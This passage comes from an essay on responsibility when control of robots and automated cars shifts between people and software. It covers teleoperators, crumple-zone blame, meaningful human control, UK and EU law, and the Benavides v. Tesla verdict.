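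Operators are also in an awkward position when the software overrules them. If the software blocks a robot from reaching for a can because it detects a hand, it may be protecting a shop assistant whom the operator cannot see. If it has mistaken a label for a hand, the operator loses time and may get a worse performance score. The software should tell the operator why it blocked the movement, and the company should review disputed cases before counting them against anyone. Operators should not be able to force the movement, because they do not bear the risk. The assistant beside the robot should be able to stop it even if the software allows the movement and the operator wants to continue.

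Each correction an operator makes can also become training data for software that may replace them. Unlike the wheelchair user, who gets a better robot by teaching it, the operator in Manila may only lose work. Companies could share the gains from this training with operators through higher pay or retraining, but an operator employed by a contractor in another country has little power to demand it.

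### Injury records that show who had control

Ordinary injury records say what hurt the worker, and rarely whether the robot was running by itself, following a remote operator or moving under the worker's own control. Suppose a company with several sites collected the following figures:

| Who had control | Hours people spent near robots | Injuries | Injuries per 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
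| The robot's software | 900,000 | 18 | 2 |
| A worker beside the robot | 50,000 | 4 | 8 |
| A remote operator | 50,000 | 8 | 16 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 30 | 3 |

Anyone who saw only the overall rate of 3 would miss the much higher rate under remote control. That higher rate would not prove that remote operators were careless, since they may take over only when something has already gone wrong. Investigators would need to compare similar situations and record who had control both at the moment of injury and in the seconds before it.

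Companies should collect the same information about stops: who or what stopped the robot, whether there was a danger, how long the restart took and what happened to the worker's target. Few stops could mean that the robot is safe or that people are afraid to press the button. Comparing the stops with near misses in the robot's sensor data would help to show which is true.

An employer with many warehouses could also test the policy directly by excluding stopped time from workers' targets at randomly chosen sites first, and at the others six months later. If injuries fell at the sites where people could stop the robot without penalty, this would support giving control to the worker at risk. If workers stopped the robot more often but injuries stayed the same, employers would have a better case for relying on automatic protective stops, provided the pace of work was not itself causing the injuries.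 Strain injuries can take months to develop, so the researchers would have to follow workers even after they changed jobs or left.

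## Who is responsible when control has changed hands

After an accident, somebody has to explain what happened, pay for the harm and perhaps face punishment. Some people argue that whoever will be held responsible should have control, so a care worker who must answer for a patient's fall should decide whether the lifting robot moves. Others argue that responsibility follows from control, so the manufacturer must answer for the fall if its software controlled the lift.

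The first argument holds only if the rule it starts from is a good one. A hospital that makes care workers answer for everything a robot does could change that rule instead of changing the robot. The second argument starts from a fact about the machine, namely who could start or stop the movement, but the answer may be a piece of software, which cannot be held to account. Gros, Tessier and Pichevin, in *Ethics and Authority Sharing for Autonomous Armed Robots*, distinguish causal responsibility, which a faulty toaster has for a house fire, from moral responsibility, which requires a conscious agent who chose the purpose of the action. A robot arm that scalds its user is only causally responsible, so one has to look for moral responsibility among the people behind it.

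It is harder to determine who is responsible when control moves back and forth. In *Variable Autonomy through Responsible Robotics* (2024), Reinmund, Salvini and colleagues reviewed 42 papers on robots whose autonomy changes during use. They found that few studies, if any, had connected such changes with responsibility.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb blame in a similar way, which protects the technology's reputation. The public and the press blame even an operator who had little control over the machine, because the operator is the person nearest to the accident and the engineers and managers who shaped the situation are farther away and harder to see.

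Her main aviation example is Air France Flight 447, whose crew lost control after ice blocked the airspeed sensors. Several features of the aircraft made their task harder. The two pilots' control sticks were not linked, so neither could feel that one was pushing forward while the other pulled back. When the nose rose too far, the computer treated the readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Lowering the nose was the right response, but it brought the readings back into range and set off the warning again. Airbus also knew the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but had not yet done so on this aircraft.

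Elish also points to a certification rule under which an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the takeover then fails, the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially have malfunctioned.

The case only partly fits her concept. The crew had control of the aircraft for more than four minutes, and Elish herself writes that they had enough information to react. The French investigators blamed the crew's responses but also named training and the aircraft's feedback, while American news reports concentrated on the pilots. The crew had a good deal of formal control but had been poorly prepared to use it. The remedies for that problem, such as better training and linked sticks, differ from the remedies for having little control.

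Blame sometimes falls on the manufacturer instead of the operator, as it did with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. Its display indicated that it had delivered no dose, so technicians repeated the treatment. Elish suggests that the manufacturer was blamed partly because investigators had months to find the software error before the press reported it. In Tempe, by contrast, video of the operator looking down appeared within days, and prosecutors later charged her but not Uber.

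The user of an assistive arm is worse off than a pilot in one respect, because the user is usually both the nearest human and the person who gets hurt. If the arm spills hot tea while the user's hand is on the joystick, the manufacturer can easily blame the user.

### Meaningful human control

Showing that the wrong person was blamed does not establish who is responsible. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) propose two conditions a system must meet for people to remain in control of it and responsible for what it does. They developed the conditions for weapons but also apply them to cars.

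The first condition, tracking, is that the system must reliably respond to the human reasons that are relevant in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on them, rather than do the right thing by chance. One example is software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It gave good results only because most of the wolves were standing in snow, and it would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf.

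The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. This person need not be steering at the time. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car, but the responsibility traces back to the decision to drink before driving.

A user steers a gripper towards their own cheek to scratch it, and the arm overrides them by stopping 10 centimetres away. To test tracking, a designer can ask what the arm would have done if the reasons had been different. It should have stopped if a muscle spasm had thrown the joystick forward, but continued if the user was moving slowly and had confirmed that they wanted to touch their face. An arm that stops in both cases is responding to distance rather than to those reasons.

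But the arm could still meet the first condition, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not require a system to track its operator's reasons. The reasons of a designer or a legislator may be enough. A company that wants to prevent all facial injuries could therefore claim that the arm is under the company's own meaningful human control. Whether that is right depends on whose reasons count as relevant, which the four views disagree about. The condition is more useful for showing that a machine responds to nobody's reasons than for deciding between two people whose reasons conflict.

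Tracing is more demanding than it looks, because at least one person must both understand the robot's limits and accept responsibility for what it does. Suppose an engineer knows that the arm's camera often misses faces in dim light, but feels no responsibility for the user's safety, assuming that a carer will always be watching. The carer accepts that responsibility, but believes the camera works in any light. If nobody else has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility, the arm fails the condition, and an injury at supper would leave what philosophers call a responsibility gap. The company could close it by telling the carer about the dim light, or by making one of its own engineers answerable for how the arm performs in real homes.

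Users and operators also have a duty to check beforehand that a system will let them do what they ought to do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that designers must not make this check too difficult. So if users could have learned of the dim-light problem only from page 140 of a manual, they have not taken on responsibility for it in any serious sense.

A robot can meet both conditions and still be used badly. Suppose a care home is short of staff, so it sets its wheelchairs not to leave the building. The chairs respond to the manager's reasons, and the manager understands what they do. The residents are wrongly confined, but the manager is clearly responsible.

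Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, apply the first condition to cars that switch between human and automated driving. They compare it with a model from traffic psychology that separates the plan for a journey from individual manoeuvres and small movements of the controls. This separation also helps with robots. A robot arm may override a user's shaky hand movement to carry out the user's plan to drink, which fits the user's reasons better than following the hand movement would.

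### Road traffic law

Legislators have to decide whose reasons count, though philosophers can leave the question open. Under Article 8 of the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic, responsibility for control falls to the driver: "Every driver shall at all times be able to control his vehicle". Interpreted strictly, this excludes any car that drives itself while its occupant reads.

The convention's member countries have loosened it twice. Since 2016, an assistance system has been acceptable if it either meets international technical rules for vehicles or can be "overridden or switched off by the driver". A system that meets the technical rules therefore need not let the driver override it or switch it off. Since 2022, the convention's requirement for a driver has been "deemed to be satisfied" while an automated driving system is in use, provided that the system complies with technical rules and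 with the law of the country where it operates. Each country still decides for itself who is responsible for a crash.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 settles who is responsible, at least for criminal law. It defines a "user-in-charge" as someone who is in the car and in a position to control it "but is not controlling it". The user-in-charge commits no offence through the way the car drives while an authorised self-driving feature is engaged. The company designated as the "authorised self-driving entity" answers to the regulator for the driving. The user-in-charge remains responsible for other matters, such as insurance.

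If the user-in-charge doesn't take over within the permitted time after a request, the protection ends and the law treats them as the driver again. A feature can get authorisation only if the car can deal safely with a person who doesn't respond, such as someone who is asleep. Regulators still have to decide how much time is enough. The government has been aiming to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027. The Act doesn't protect someone using a driver assistance system that needs constant supervision, however much of the driving it does.

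This is the clearest legal example of responsibility following control. It works because a car's authorised feature is either engaged or not. When a robot arm blends its user's commands with its own, there is no clear point at which control changes hands, so a law modelled on the British one would have to set how large the software's share must be before the user stops being responsible.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

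Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to be designed so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against trusting it too much, and "disregard, override or reverse" its output. The system must also have a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt "in a safe state", which is close to requiring a fallback state.

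The article requires that somebody can override the machine, but that person need not be the one using it. A care home could give the override to a nurse but not to the resident in the wheelchair. Another article requires organisations to choose overseers with the necessary "competence, training and authority", which should prevent the worst crumple zones. Neither article settles who pays if the overseer fails. The word "effectively" will also need interpreting. An operator with two seconds to respond can nominally override a machine, but the research on takeovers suggests that many would be too late.

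Nobody has to comply yet with the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as software that screens job applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The duties will apply to an assistive arm only if it falls into one of these groups. The Act leaves cars mainly to separate vehicle rules.

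### Benavides v. Tesla

An American jury had to divide responsibility between a driver and a carmaker without such a statute. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver assistance on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a T-junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck two people standing nearby. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly injured.

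The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) sets out the facts as they stood before trial. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on that road, but McGee had overridden the limit by pressing the accelerator. Control was therefore shared, with McGee setting the speed and the software keeping the car in its lane. The two sides disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had also disabled automatic braking.

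The evidence against the driver was strong. He admitted that he knew it was his job to watch for stop signs, and that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, which is 11 seconds at 62 mph. An expert for the victims conceded that his phone might have distracted him even in a car without Autopilot.

There was also strong evidence against Tesla. According to the owner's manual, the steering function was for motorways and similar roads, but the car let McGee use it on a two-lane country road. In three months he had 23 "strikeouts", in which the car withdrew Autopilot because he wasn't paying attention. He often pulled over, put the car into park and back into drive, and carried on with Autopilot. On the day of the crash he had already had one strikeout and was one warning away from another. Tesla's systems had recorded all this, but the company did not significantly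 restrict his use. In the last moments, the car detected the stop sign, the parked Chevrolet and a pedestrian, but it did not sound a warning or brake.

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). He was not a defendant, because he had already settled with the victims. Tesla had to pay about $43 million in compensation for its third of the fault, and $200 million in punitive damages.

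The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla has appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, where the case is pending (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc*, 2026). Florida's attorney general has sided with Tesla. A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make such systems failed in March, but its sponsor can reintroduce it, according to Electrek.

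Tesla's supporters rely heavily on the override. U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026) argues that no ordinary buyer in 2019 would have expected a car to "retake control" from a driver who was steering and accelerating. It adds that a car that braked for hazards outside its lane would also brake for hazards that weren't there. The second point is fair, since false braking can cause crashes. The first is weaker, because the court treated it as undisputed that the car was still steering. McGee had taken over one part of the driving and left the rest to the software. Stempel's *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (2025) reports that he testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision, which was one of the judge's reasons for not treating him as solely responsible. The judge also thought the warnings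 might be hard to find in a touchscreen manual.

A split verdict suits these facts better than blaming one side alone, but the jury had no formula for the figure of 67 per cent, and another jury might have chosen 50 or 90. In an earlier trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, where the driver had been drinking, the jury put no blame on Tesla, as Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* recounts.

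The verdict is less reassuring for robot users than it may seem, because Benavides Leon and Angulo were bystanders. Marquette Law School points out that a driver who sued Tesla after the same finding would get nothing in most states, because the driver was mostly at fault. Someone injured by their own robot arm could lose for the same reason if a jury decided that their use of the joystick caused two thirds of the harm.

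### Records of who had control

The jury could weigh these arguments because the car had recorded much of what happened. Its log showed that McGee was alerted 66 seconds before the crash that the cruise control would not brake while he was pressing the accelerator. The log also showed that Autopilot switched itself off 1.65 seconds before impact, with a visual alert and no stated cause. The car was then about 46 metres from the collision. McGee formally had full control at impact but had received it too late to use it, so a record of only the mode at impact would have been misleading.

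The same applies to shared control, where the joystick may be moving while the software decides where the arm goes. Suppose an arm logs the following before it spills hot tea:

| Time | User's command | Software's share of control | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | Forward | 30% | The arm carries the cup towards the user |
| 1.2 s | Forward | 30% | The camera detects an obstacle, with no signal to the user |
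| 1.5 s | Forward | 100% | The software turns the arm left |
| 1.9 s | Hard right | 100% | A chime sounds |
| 2.1 s | Hard right | 100% | The cup tips over |

A carer who saw the accident might report that the user jerked the joystick and spilled the tea. The log shows that the user's push had no effect because the software had taken full control 0.6 seconds before the spill. It also shows that the software announced this 0.4 seconds late. The log does not show whether the obstacle was real, so investigators need the camera images. They also need to know which version of the software was running and which settings the user had chosen.

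UN Regulation 157, which covers automated driving on motorways, already requires cars to record when the system was switched on or off, issued a takeover request or began an emergency manoeuvre. The timestamps are accurate only to about a second, which would be too coarse to show who had control when the tea spilled.

Records help only if both sides can get them. In the Tesla case, the victims' lawyers wanted a "collision snapshot" of what the car's cameras had detected. According to The Spokesman-Review, they turned to a hacker who was confident he could find it on the car's computer. Few people injured by a robot could do that. The EU's revised product liability law, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, lets a court presume that a product was defective if the manufacturer withholds relevant evidence. That gives companies a reason to keep good logs and hand them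 over. A short recording around each intervention or accident is enough, in a home as in a warehouse.

Even good records of who had control may not settle who was responsible. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that US investigators found that a driver who crashed into a house in Texas, killing a 76-year-old woman, had pressed the accelerator all the way down. This establishes who controlled the speed, but not whether the driver meant to press the brake or whether the car should have refused to accelerate.

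### When everyone is partly responsible

Critics of shared responsibility object that it leaves nobody answerable. The user blames the software, the manufacturer blames the installer, and the installer followed the manufacturer's instructions. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Dividing fault by percentage may not solve it. Suppose a faulty arm causes injuries costing $9 million a year, and a sensor costing $5 million a year would prevent them all. If courts put a third of the fault on the manufacturer each time, it pays $3 million a year, which is less than the sensor costs, so it has no financial reason to fit one. The users bear the other $6 million but can't fit the sensor.

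Gros and colleagues suggest naming one responsible person in advance. For an armed robot, this would be the closest person in the chain of command who decided to deploy it, who would answer for it as a master answers for a servant. This settles who is responsible without a long investigation. However, a commander who cannot understand the robot's software would be another crumple zone, blamed for failures they had little power to prevent, and without an investigation the fault would not be found.

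It is better to separate blame from payment, because only payments have to add up to a fixed total, the cost of the harm. If an engineer ships a robot arm with a known fault and a carer ignores a warning about it, the carer's bad conduct doesn't make the engineer's any better. Both can owe a full explanation and face the penalty their own conduct deserves.

The law can require one party to compensate the injured person first and then let that party recover the money from whoever was at fault. Britain already does this for self-driving cars. Under a 2018 law, the insurer pays when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, and can then claim against the manufacturer or anyone else responsible. The victim does not have to work out who had control. In Florida, by contrast, Tesla owes only its own third of the compensation. If McGee had not settled and had no money, the victims could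 have gone uncompensated for more than $85 million of the losses the jury found.

For assistive robots, the manufacturer or its insurer is usually the best party to pay first, because it has the logs and can change the design. In the example of the $5 million sensor, a manufacturer would fit the sensor if it had to pay the whole $9 million and could recover money only from people who had misused the arm. Manufacturers would pass some of the cost on to buyers, for whom an arm is already expensive. They might also restrict what users can do, to avoid claims. To prevent such restrictions, the law should let users knowingly accept the ordinary risks of their own choices, such as pouring their own tea, while the manufacturer remains liable for faults and for interventions the user did not agree to.
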